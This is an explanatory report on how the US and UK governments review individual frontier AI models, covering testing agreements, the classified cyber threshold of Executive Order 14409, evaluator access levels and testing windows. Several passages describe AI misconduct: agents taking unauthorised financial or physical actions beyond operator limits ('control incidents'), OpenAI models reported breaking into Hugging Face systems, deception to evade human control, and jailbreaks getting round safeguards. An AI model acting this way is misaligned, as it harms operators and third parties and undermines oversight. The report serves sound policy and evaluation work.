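# Government oversight of individual high-risk AI models before and after deployment

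## What it means for a government to oversee a single AI model

When a government oversees an individual AI model, officials examine what that model can do, assess the safeguards against harmful use, and try to influence who gets it and when. General AI regulation, by contrast, sets duties for every company that fits a description and leaves each company to meet them. Starting in 2024, the United States and the United Kingdom tested individual models by agreement with their developers. In June 2026, the US government used export controls to force Claude Fable 5, a model that the San Francisco company Anthropic had already released, off the market for 18 days.

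### A rule for everyone, a decision about one model

The clearest American example of a general rule is *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from any company building a "dual-use foundation model", the order's term for a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Until the department set more detailed technical conditions, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23. The order named no company, and a developer could tell whether a model met the threshold by counting the operations used to train it.

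In April 2026, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public because of its skill at breaking into software. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that the White House told the company it opposed the plan, and gives security and computing power as the reasons. The objection concerned one model and one group of users, and Anthropic could not have predicted it from the number of operations used to train the model.

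This second kind of decision is needed partly because of the technology. New capabilities are unpredictable and researchers still understand too little about how models work, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarises an international scientific review. Training compute measures the computation used to train a model, which is only a rough guide to what the model can do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability instead of fixed thresholds for size and compute. It adds that the boundary moves with a model's tools, permissions and operating environment, so the same model can call for a different judgement in a chat window than when it has broad access to a computer network.

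The rest of the reason is political. The United States revoked its general rule in January 2025 and did not replace it with a comparable federal duty. When a model later alarmed officials, they had no standing procedure to apply and dealt with the company directly. Binding rules were scarce elsewhere too. In early 2026, IISD, a sustainable-development institute, reported that only a few regulatory regimes had begun to turn risk-management practices into legal requirements.

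Under case-by-case oversight, developers may not know what standards they have to meet. Rinehart (2026), in *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, calls the new arrangement "an ad hoc licensing regime" and objects that developers must now satisfy standards "devised in secret". A company can read a published rule and comply with it or challenge it in court, but it has much less to comply with or challenge when an official has formed a view of its newest model. The objection is strongest where the test is classified, as it is under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, and barely applies to voluntary testing that leaves the release decision to the company.

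A general rule based on a model's abilities still leads to decisions about individual models. Executive Order 14110, issued more than two years before Mythos Preview, listed automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws among the abilities that made a model dual-use. Nobody can apply such a rule by counting the operations used to train a model. Someone has to test the model and decide whether it has the ability.

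### The vocabulary

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached at the time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a looser description, "particularly capable general-purpose AI". Under either description, a model loses the label as newer models surpass it. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which set out voluntary commitments AI companies made to the US government in July 2023, covered models more powerful overall than any then released. It gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of the existing frontier, though neither is close to the frontier now.

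A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause severe harm. Executive Order 14110 gives three examples: making it substantially easier for non-experts to build or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across many targets; and evading human control through deception. Under the order's definition, a model with such an ability counts as dual-use even if its developer releases it with technical protections against misuse. What a model can do is a separate question from how well those protections work.

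A model's safeguards are training that teaches it to refuse certain requests, limits on who gets access, monitoring of use, and classifiers. A classifier is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it judges harmful. Because it is separate from the main model, a developer can loosen it for some customers only. Anthropic does this for security professionals who qualify for its verification programme, according to an October 2026 notice on its *Project Glasswing* page (2026). Safeguards have improved, but users still find jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A jailbreak is often just a cleverly worded prompt.

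Developers and governments use red-teaming, a structured effort in which testers act as adversaries, to find such weaknesses before outsiders do. The developer then reports its tests and its reasons for releasing the model in a system card. This follows one of the 2023 promises, in which companies agreed to publish a report with each major new model covering its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to publish. A system card is therefore detailed, but it is the developer's account of its own product. Many developers also publish a frontier AI safety framework, a set of if-then commitments to take given measures if a model reaches given thresholds of capability.

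An overseer can do different things at each stage of a model's development and release. In training, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, until it performs well. Then, in internal use, the company's own staff run the finished or nearly finished model. In a limited release, selected outsiders get access, and in a public release, anyone who accepts the terms can use it. Some developers publish the weights themselves, which is close to irreversible because nobody can recall the copies.

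The stages before and after deployment overlap in practice. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, its staff and many of its partners had already been using the model for weeks to look for software flaws. A system card does not imply that a model is on sale either, since Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview without releasing the model to the public, as Willison (2026) pointed out that day in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing*. "Pre-deployment testing" usually means evaluation before a model reaches the public or outside customers, so it can begin after the model has been in use inside the company for some time. Executive Order 14110 tried to cover an earlier stage by asking for reports on training that was still under way or only planned.

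### The institutions

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models for the British government. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Security Management, *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*) and has no statutory power to forbid a release.

Its American counterpart has had three names. After Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and MeriTalk noted that the new name dropped the word "safety". At the time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". In autumn 2026 it became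 the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump had begun calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence". Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* dates the change to September.

The second renaming barely changed the body's official tasks. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the one in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* of 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". On both lists, the body makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations focused on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and guards against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The last task makes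 it an advocate for the industry whose models it tests. The text below keeps the name CAISI.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US Defense Department's signals-intelligence agency, has classified knowledge of computer intrusion that CAISI cannot openly use in its unclassified work. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and has legal powers to demand information. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates the country's internet and requires providers of public generative AI services to complete security assessment and filing.

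### From promises to single cases, 2023 to 2026

In the July 2023 commitments, companies promised to test their models, let outsiders test them, protect unreleased weights and share information about risks with governments. The promises were voluntary, and the companies intended them to last until regulation on the same subjects came into force. The White House called them a first step towards binding obligations.

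Three months later, Executive Order 14110 made part of this compulsory under the Defense Production Act, a statute on industrial supply for national defence. Companies had to report the results of their red-team tests, including tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons, exploit software or copy itself. This duty did not require the government to test anything, though later accounts have blurred the point. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) carries a correction stating that the order required developers to submit their own results and did not provide for independent government tests.

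The US government tested AI models with their developers' consent. On 29 August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, the first of their kind. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes them as a framework for access to major new models before and after public release. The institute planned to work with its British partner to suggest safety improvements to the companies. Jackson's (2024) *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* reported that the agreements were not legally binding. The two institutes later carried out a joint pre-deployment test, according to NIST's news listings.

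President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 rescinded actions. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), published in the Federal Register, which made "global AI dominance" the aim of federal policy. It ordered officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with that aim. Compulsory reporting ended, but the voluntary agreements remained in place. CAISI continued to test models, including one from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to shift its focus from safety to accelerating AI development.

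Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had developed many of the related exploits without human steering. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. These are the developer's claims about its own model, but some can be checked because Anthropic published technical details of some flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. Anthropic also attributed the model's hacking skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning, which implies that other developers' models would soon acquire the same skill.

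Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two sides failed to agree on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The dispute was in court when White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 17 April. The administration was then seeking wider access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026), but by the end of the month it was opposing wider access for others. A government that wants to use a model has its own interest in who else gets it, which makes its security objections harder for outsiders to assess.

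Mythos probably sped up a change of stance that some officials had already begun. AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026), relaying the New York Times, calls the model the immediate catalyst. It also mentions public anxiety about jobs and energy costs, concern in both parties in Congress, and the departure in March of David Sacks, the White House adviser who had championed deregulation. One of Axios's sources said that a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of models for government use was being developed before Mythos appeared.

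Administration officials disagreed about how much power a review should give the government. Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said on 6 May that future models should be released only after being proven safe, "just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). Developers would then need permission to release a model. Other officials favoured a system in which the government would see each model first but could not block its release, according to a New York Times passage in Slashdot's *White House Considers Vetting AI Models Before They Are Released* (2026). This would give officials early warning and whatever influence they could gain from it. The Decoder wrote that the system was reportedly modelled on British arrangements. Meanwhile, CAISI expanded voluntary testing by signing agreements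 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* called a "sharp change" from the earlier approach.

### The decisions an overseer faces

A government overseeing a single model faces much the same decisions whichever oversight design it prefers, roughly in the order below. Statutes settle some of these decisions in advance in the European Union and China, while officials and developers in the United States and the United Kingdom have mostly worked them out as they went.

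1. Decide which models need review, and by what sign to recognise them: compute, measured capability or the developer's own warning.
2. Arrange who tests the model, how early, and with how much access to its inner workings and to versions without safeguards.
3. Find out what the model can do, in particular whether it has a dangerous capability.
4. Judge whether the safeguards would hold against people who try to get round them.
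5. Set conditions on release: who may use the model, for what purpose, and in what order access widens.
6. Watch the model once it is in use, and settle who must report misuse, new jailbreaks and accidents.
7. Decide when a problem justifies suspending a released model, under which legal power, and what the developer must do to get it back on the market.
8. Turn what officials learned from one case into rules that the next developer can read beforehand.

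## Deciding which models need review

No government can examine every new model closely, so officials have to choose which ones to review. They can base the choice on the amount of computation used in training, the model's performance in tests, or the developer's own announcement that the model has become dangerous. In June 2026 the United States chose to use a classified test that measures only skill at computer intrusion.

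| Trigger | What it needs | Who decides | When the answer comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A count of the operations used in training | The developer counts, against a number fixed in law | Before training starts |
| Measured capability | The model itself, a set of tests and people able to run them | Whoever sets the pass mark and reads the results | Once there is a trained model to test |
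| Developer's declaration | The developer's safety framework and its internal test results | The developer | When the developer chooses to report |

### Compute, capability and the developer's word

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, and therefore extra duties, if its training used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that California's SB 1047 and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a 2026 bill, use the same threshold as Executive Order 14110, 10^26 operations.

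For the usual kind of language model, a common estimate of the number of training operations is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. A model with 200 billion weights trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is just above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of the American figure.

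Because compute is only a rough guide to ability, a dangerous model can fall below the threshold. If a new training method is twice as efficient, a model that would have needed 1.2 × 10^25 operations needs only 6 × 10^24 and drops out of the EU's presumption. De Mooy adds that a developer can plan a training run to stop short of the threshold. Later steps such as fine-tuning can also change what a model does while adding too little computation to push it over. Conversely, a company that trains inefficiently can exceed the threshold with a mediocre model. De Mooy therefore treats compute as a screen for deciding whom to look at, but rejects it as a definition of risk.

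A capability test measures what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks from the field that worries them, such as finding an exploitable flaw in a program, and compare its score with a threshold. This catches capable models that were trained too efficiently to reach a compute threshold. But someone has to build the tasks and keep them current, and a developer planning a training run cannot be sure whether the finished model will reach the capability threshold. Testers who give a model the wrong tools or too little time will underrate it. They can also overrate a model that does well on laboratory exercises but would fail against a defended network.

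Under a safety framework, the developer tests its own model, interprets the results and announces when the model has reached a threshold. The developer knows a new model earliest and best, and the American order of June 2026 grew out of a developer's warning, Anthropic's April announcement about Mythos Preview. But developers also have a conflict of interest. A company has a reason to interpret a borderline result as harmless if it has a launch date to meet, or as alarming if it wants attention for its security work. Companies also set different thresholds, so a capability that one company announces as having reached its threshold may not prompt an announcement at another.

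The tests can give conflicting results for real models. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model. If the legal compute threshold lay between the two, officials would review the weaker model but not the stronger one. If it lay below both, they would review both, but ranking them by compute would wrongly make GPT-4.5 the more urgent.

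A capability test ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4.5 if it covers a skill at which GPT-5 is better. A developer declares a model only when it judges that the model has crossed a threshold, so declarations would separate the two only if OpenAI judged that GPT-5 had crossed a threshold that GPT-4.5 had not.

De Mooy would use a published screen, then test the models it flags for dangerous capabilities, and review a model again when later training changes it. A low compute threshold does little harm as a screen, since a false alarm leads only to some extra testing. It still misses small, efficient models, and officials would depend on developers to report those.

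### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, clause by clause

President Trump signed the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* on 2 June 2026. Section 3 contains no compute threshold. It gave the job of deciding which models need review to the Treasury Secretary; the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the defence secretary), acting through the director of the NSA; and the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of CISA, the federal civilian cybersecurity agency. They had 60 days. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, had only a consulting role, through the director of NIST.

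Clause (a) requires a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a threshold above which a model counts as a covered frontier model. The order contains no further public definition. Officials share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the assessment of its own model.

The NSA director makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials. NIST is not on this second list. The wording leaves some doubt about whether "such a determination" means setting the threshold or placing a particular model above it, but the NSA has a leading role in both. The law firm Ropes & Gray calls it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian body such as NIST, lead the evaluation of commercial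 products.

Clause (b) requires officials to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under its first part, a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation. American review therefore still depends on developers submitting their models. The NSA measures the capability, but before release it will normally be able to measure only the models that companies submit.

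Under the second part of clause (b), a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", subject to terms on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The period ends when the first outside organisations receive the model, which may be weeks before public release, though press accounts often describe it as the 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum period and attaches no pass or fail to the review. It also leaves open what happens if officials have not finished when the time runs out. De Mooy proposes that the developer should then be free to release the model, unless the government invokes a defined legal power and states its reasons.

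Under the last part of clause (b), which gives no selection criteria, the government and the developer choose the trusted partners together. The stated aim is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Section 2 of the order, which has a similar purpose, directs CISA to help agencies, states and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks get access to covered models where appropriate. The order thus treats covered models both as dangers to check and as tools for defenders.

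Clause (c) bars anyone from reading section 3 as authority for a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". According to Just Security, the administration could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway without an existing or new statute. The clause limits only section 3. Section 5 preserves every power that other laws give to federal agencies, and ten days after the signing the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models.

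The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the programme is voluntary "in name only". It notes that two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to a government request to start GPT-5.6 with a limited preview. The disclaimer and the export controls are legally compatible, but a developer deciding whether to volunteer will see export controls as a possible consequence of refusing. A company that disputes its designation cannot sue under the order, since section 5 creates no enforceable rights.

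### The framework of August 2026

The White House announced on 3 August that it had met the deadline, but would not reveal the framework's contents or when companies would start using it (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The next day, officials went through it with invited companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, names Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, along with "a variety of smaller companies". But Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, cites Semafor's account that officials generally left out smaller and open-source developers.

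Outsiders know the definition only through people briefed at those meetings, who told reporters for Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. They said the framework excludes open models, and they found no clear definition of "state-of-the-art". Their account differs somewhat from the order, which has a cyber threshold and does not distinguish between open and closed models. Staged access through trusted partners is poorly suited to weights that anyone will soon be able to download, but excluding open models leaves out the only kind of release that nobody can take back.

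The administration has not published the framework. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Within days the government handed over 132 pages of records, but officials had blacked out nearly everything of substance. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces some of the records.

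On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director refused to release any of the 30 further records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The government's index of the withheld records, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises, gives away a little:

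- The framework is seven pages long, dated 31 July, and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models".
- Twenty-eight records are messages to AI companies identifying the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The earliest dates from 25 June, so officials were apparently treating at least one model as covered five weeks before the framework's date.
- For the legal basis of the framework, the government pointed to a single record, a draft of the executive order from May.

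Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal by 6 November.

### The dispute over classified criteria

The NSA helps write the benchmark, and its director decides which models exceed it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that this leaves nobody outside the process with the expertise to catch errors. A benchmark that was too easy would subject ordinary models to review, and one that was too hard would let dangerous models avoid it.

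Liu proposes that the Defense Department appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies concerned. They do not rely on money from AI developers, so they have no stake in whether a model gets the label. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. Liu concedes that the extra step would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable.

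The proposal would make assessors independent of the companies but much less independent of the NSA, because the centres work under contract to the department the NSA belongs to. The assessors could probably spot a badly designed test, but they seem less likely to resist if the department wanted a particular answer.

Critics also object to keeping the criteria secret. Secrecy leaves developers unsure whether their models are covered, and Ropes & Gray warns that it lets the criteria bypass the public comment that federal standards usually go through. A commentator quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that most staff at AI companies lack security clearances. The engineers who build a model may therefore be unable to read the standard it has to meet.

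More than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from the consumer group Public Citizen to the free-market R Street Institute. According to Stan's summary of the letter, they argue that secrecy entrenches the largest developers and leaves everyone else to work without seeing the framework. The scheme is also voluntary, and Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports worries in the industry that firms left out of the briefing will not opt in because they know so little about it.

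There is a good case for keeping the benchmark itself secret. A realistic test of hacking skill contains realistic attacks, and publishing it would show adversaries which techniques the NSA knows and which it considers dangerous. A developer who had the questions could also train a model to score just under the threshold. The White House has argued that tests touching on national security could contain classified information. Its reason for withholding the trusted partners' names is that they come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted, according to the government's October letter.

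None of this obviously applies to a seven-page description of how a company takes part. In August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) described the framework as unpublished but not classified. A White House spokesperson quoted in TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* appeared to accept the distinction, saying that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". In October, however, the government invoked the Act's exemption for classified national security information, among others, and claimed that disclosure could cause "grave damage". If the framework was unclassified in August, the government has not publicly explained what changed.

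De Mooy proposes that officials publish the kinds of capability that trigger designation, the standard of evidence, and how the NSA director decides, but keep the test questions secret. She cites export controls, for which the US government has for decades published technical thresholds, such as encryption key lengths, while keeping its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government tested anything. An adversary would learn very little from a statement that the United States reviews models able to break into software on their own, which Executive Order 14110 already disclosed in 2023.

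Outsiders cannot easily infer the standard from past decisions either. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), and Congress began asking in August why the center's reports on AI systems were no longer public.

### What a cyber-only threshold misses

Clause (a) measures only skill at computer intrusion, so a model that could guide a non-expert towards a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into software would fall below the threshold. This gap matters less for the largest general-purpose models if Anthropic is right that hacking skill comes from general ability in coding and reasoning, since a model strong enough to be dangerous in biology would then tend to do well on the cyber test too. The gap matters a great deal for specialised models trained on genetic sequences, because there is no reason to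 expect them to be good at hacking. Executive Order 14110 covered those models separately.

CAISI can still examine biological and chemical risks under its voluntary agreements, but a worrying result does not make a model "covered" under clause (a). The phrase "national security risks" in the reported definition may mean that the August framework is broader than the order, though nobody outside the process can check. Judging from the leaks, the AI Now Institute says in *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* that the framework does not seem to address many of the core concerns about AI safety.

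Capability thresholds are least suited to loss of control. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, take significant actions that nobody instructed and that exceed their operator's limits. *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, in National Law Review, explains that the agencies distinguish these control incidents, which originate in the AI system, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system. The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised use of physical machinery. They do not count an act as a control incident if an attacker tricked the agent into it with a planted instruction.

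A hacking benchmark measures what a model can do when testers ask it to, but control incidents depend on what it does without being asked. Two models with the same cyber score could behave very differently when working unsupervised on a long task with internet access, yet both would fall on the same side of the NSA's threshold. The score is still useful because an agent that is good at intrusion can do more damage when it departs from its instructions. In July, for example, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

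De Mooy raises a further problem with every threshold that applies to a single model. Companies increasingly combine several models into systems of agents that share memory, use outside tools and pass work to one another. Some of the risk then comes from the permissions each agent has and from how one agent's failure spreads to the others. She would extend designation to the whole system and hold whoever assembles it accountable, even if another company trained the models.

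## Arranging who tests the model and what access they get

CAISI and UK AISI have no legal power to demand a model, so they test what developers agree to hand over. An agreement with the developer sets when testing starts, which version of the model the testers get and what they may do with it.

### What a testing agreement contains

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the main terms:

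- CAISI evaluates models before the public can use them and can assess them again after release.
- Developers "frequently" supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. A tester using the ordinary product would mostly measure how often it refuses.
- Testing can take place in classified environments.
- Staff from other agencies may join an evaluation. They also give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts that CAISI convenes.
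- The two sides share information, and the developer may use it to make "voluntary product improvements".

Classified testing was a change for CAISI, whose official task was to lead unclassified evaluations. Testers in a classified facility can use attack techniques that the government keeps secret, but they may then not be able to tell the developer's engineers exactly what they found.

NIST adds that CAISI renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST does not name those partners, but The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* identifies the earlier agreements as those with OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither account specifies which clauses changed.

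The announcement leaves out most of what an outsider would need to judge the agreements. It gives no minimum period of access and does not make clear whether a company must submit every major model or may choose which to submit. It also leaves open whether testers can see a model's internal workings or the developer's own test records, how long the government may keep a model, and who decides on publication. Some confidentiality terms presumably exist, since CAISI had tested unreleased models and did not name them, but the wording of those terms is not public. The announcement also mentions no limit on using a model for purposes other than testing. Such a limit matters if intelligence agencies take part, because a model with its safeguards removed can also be used for hacking.

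In May, soon after this summary was posted, the Commerce Department removed it from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

The British arrangements are even less visible. UK AISI had early access to Google DeepMind's Gemini 3. In January 2026 the government was asked in Parliament whether the institute had received the same access to the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. AI minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on the models it tests (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Outsiders therefore learn of a British test mainly when UK AISI or the developer chooses to disclose it.

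### Levels of access

A model may fail a test of a dangerous capability because it lacks the ability, because it refused, because a classifier blocked its answer, or because the testers asked in the wrong way. Deeper access lets testers rule out more of these explanations.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access into three levels, each combining model access with information from the developer.

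| Level | Access to the model | Information from the developer | What a tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Send requests and read answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning or with safeguards switched off | Minimal, such as a statement that internal tests found nothing contradictory | A dangerous ability or weakness exists, if the tests find one; finding none is weak evidence |
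| AL2, "grey-box" | Also see the probabilities behind each answer and some internal activity, and train the model further on chosen data | Substantial, including the methods and sample sizes of internal tests | A more reliable upper estimate of what the model can do, and some idea of whether the developer's tests were sound |
| AL3, "white-box" | Also inspect and alter the model's internal states, and examine its classifiers separately | Comprehensive, including full test reports and red-teaming transcripts | The most accurate estimate available, with the developer's claims checked against its records |

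AL2 access improves on AL1 partly because testers can estimate the probability of a rare answer without waiting for it to appear. Suppose a model gives a correct and dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester with AL1 access, who can only send requests, has about a 90% chance (0.999^100) of never seeing that answer in 100 attempts. A tester with AL2 access, who can see the model's probabilities, can take a known correct answer and calculate how likely the model is to write it. This works for short answers but much less well for long tasks such as breaking into a network, where success depends on many steps and on how the target responds.

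A model that has learned to refuse may still have the underlying knowledge, and a small amount of further training on suitable examples can bring it out. Someone who stole the model could do the same, so testers who skip this step may underestimate what a thief would get. At AL3, testers can also look for abilities and behaviour that do not show up in the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues cite research in which manipulating a model's internal states revealed capabilities that ordinary questioning had missed.

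Evaluators with access to the developer's records can check whether the company has reported its own results fairly, which they cannot do by testing the model alone. A developer might, for instance, publish only results obtained with the safeguards on, which make a model look less dangerous than it would be after a jailbreak. Full transcripts would reveal this, but evaluators often get less. OpenAI once assured METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, but evaluators have to take such assurances on trust.

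Under this classification, CAISI's access to versions with reduced safeguards is still black-box, because testers can only send requests and read answers. These versions do help testers interpret a low score, since they rule out refusals and classifiers as the cause. Nothing in NIST's announcement shows that CAISI gets more access than this. Charnock and colleagues consider AL1 suitable for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for cases where the decision to deploy depends on the results. A model that crosses the NSA's classified threshold seems to call for at least AL2.

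Developers have security reasons to limit outside access to their models. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven security risks of such access, including theft of the model, leaked login details and access that continues after the evaluation should have ended. Google supported the project, which covers only private evaluators, but a government laboratory holding a leading model would be at least as attractive a target for foreign spies. Many of these risks are smaller if the model stays on the developer's servers and testers work on site or through an interface that exposes selected internal data. But the developer can then watch the government's tests, which is a problem when the test questions are secret.

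### The length of the window

UK AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, testers can run existing benchmarks and try the obvious attacks. They usually don't have time to design new tests, build the software tools a model needs to perform at its full ability, or repeat runs that went wrong.

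The window of up to 30 days in Executive Order 14409 is about as long as the European window of twenty business days, or four weeks. But the American figure is a maximum, so a developer who offers five days still participates.

A month is a long time in this industry because leading models are soon overtaken. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, and from February 2024 to June 2026 the leading model typically stayed on top of that index for about seven weeks. The full 30-day window is about 60% as long as a typical lead, and a one-week test is about 14% as long.

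A review should delay a launch by about a month at most, and usually by less, because the government can work while the company runs its own final tests and preparations. If all the leading companies accept the same wait, the order of launches hardly changes. But a company that volunteers when its closest rival does not falls behind that rival by the full length of the delay. A voluntary scheme is therefore least attractive when two companies are nearly level, which is also when they are most tempted to hurry their own safety work.

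Officials, by contrast, may have too little time. If a new model takes the lead every seven weeks, there will be seven or eight such models a year. A team that gave each one the full 30 days would spend about 220 days a year on those models alone. Several developers may also submit models in the same month. If testers find a serious flaw on day 25, the developer has five days to fix it, and the testers have no time to check the repair unless the developer agrees to delay the release.

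Starting earlier would help, but an unfinished model keeps changing. Charnock and colleagues warn that even within 20 business days, the version under test may come to differ too much from the one the developer releases. Testers can start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one, but they need access throughout the period and enough staff to do part of the work twice.

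### What the testing bodies can afford

AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, because it also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and UK AISI's budget at almost six times that. Both estimates imply a UK AISI budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISI.

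The testing budget affects the results. An AI agent given more computing power can make more attempts and work for longer, so a low-budget test may make it look weaker than it is. In July, UK AISI warned that any estimate of a model's cyber risk should be read together with the computing budget behind it (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). A state-backed attacker might spend far more than a government tester can. If CAISI reports that a model failed to break into a network, readers first need to know how much CAISI spent on the test.

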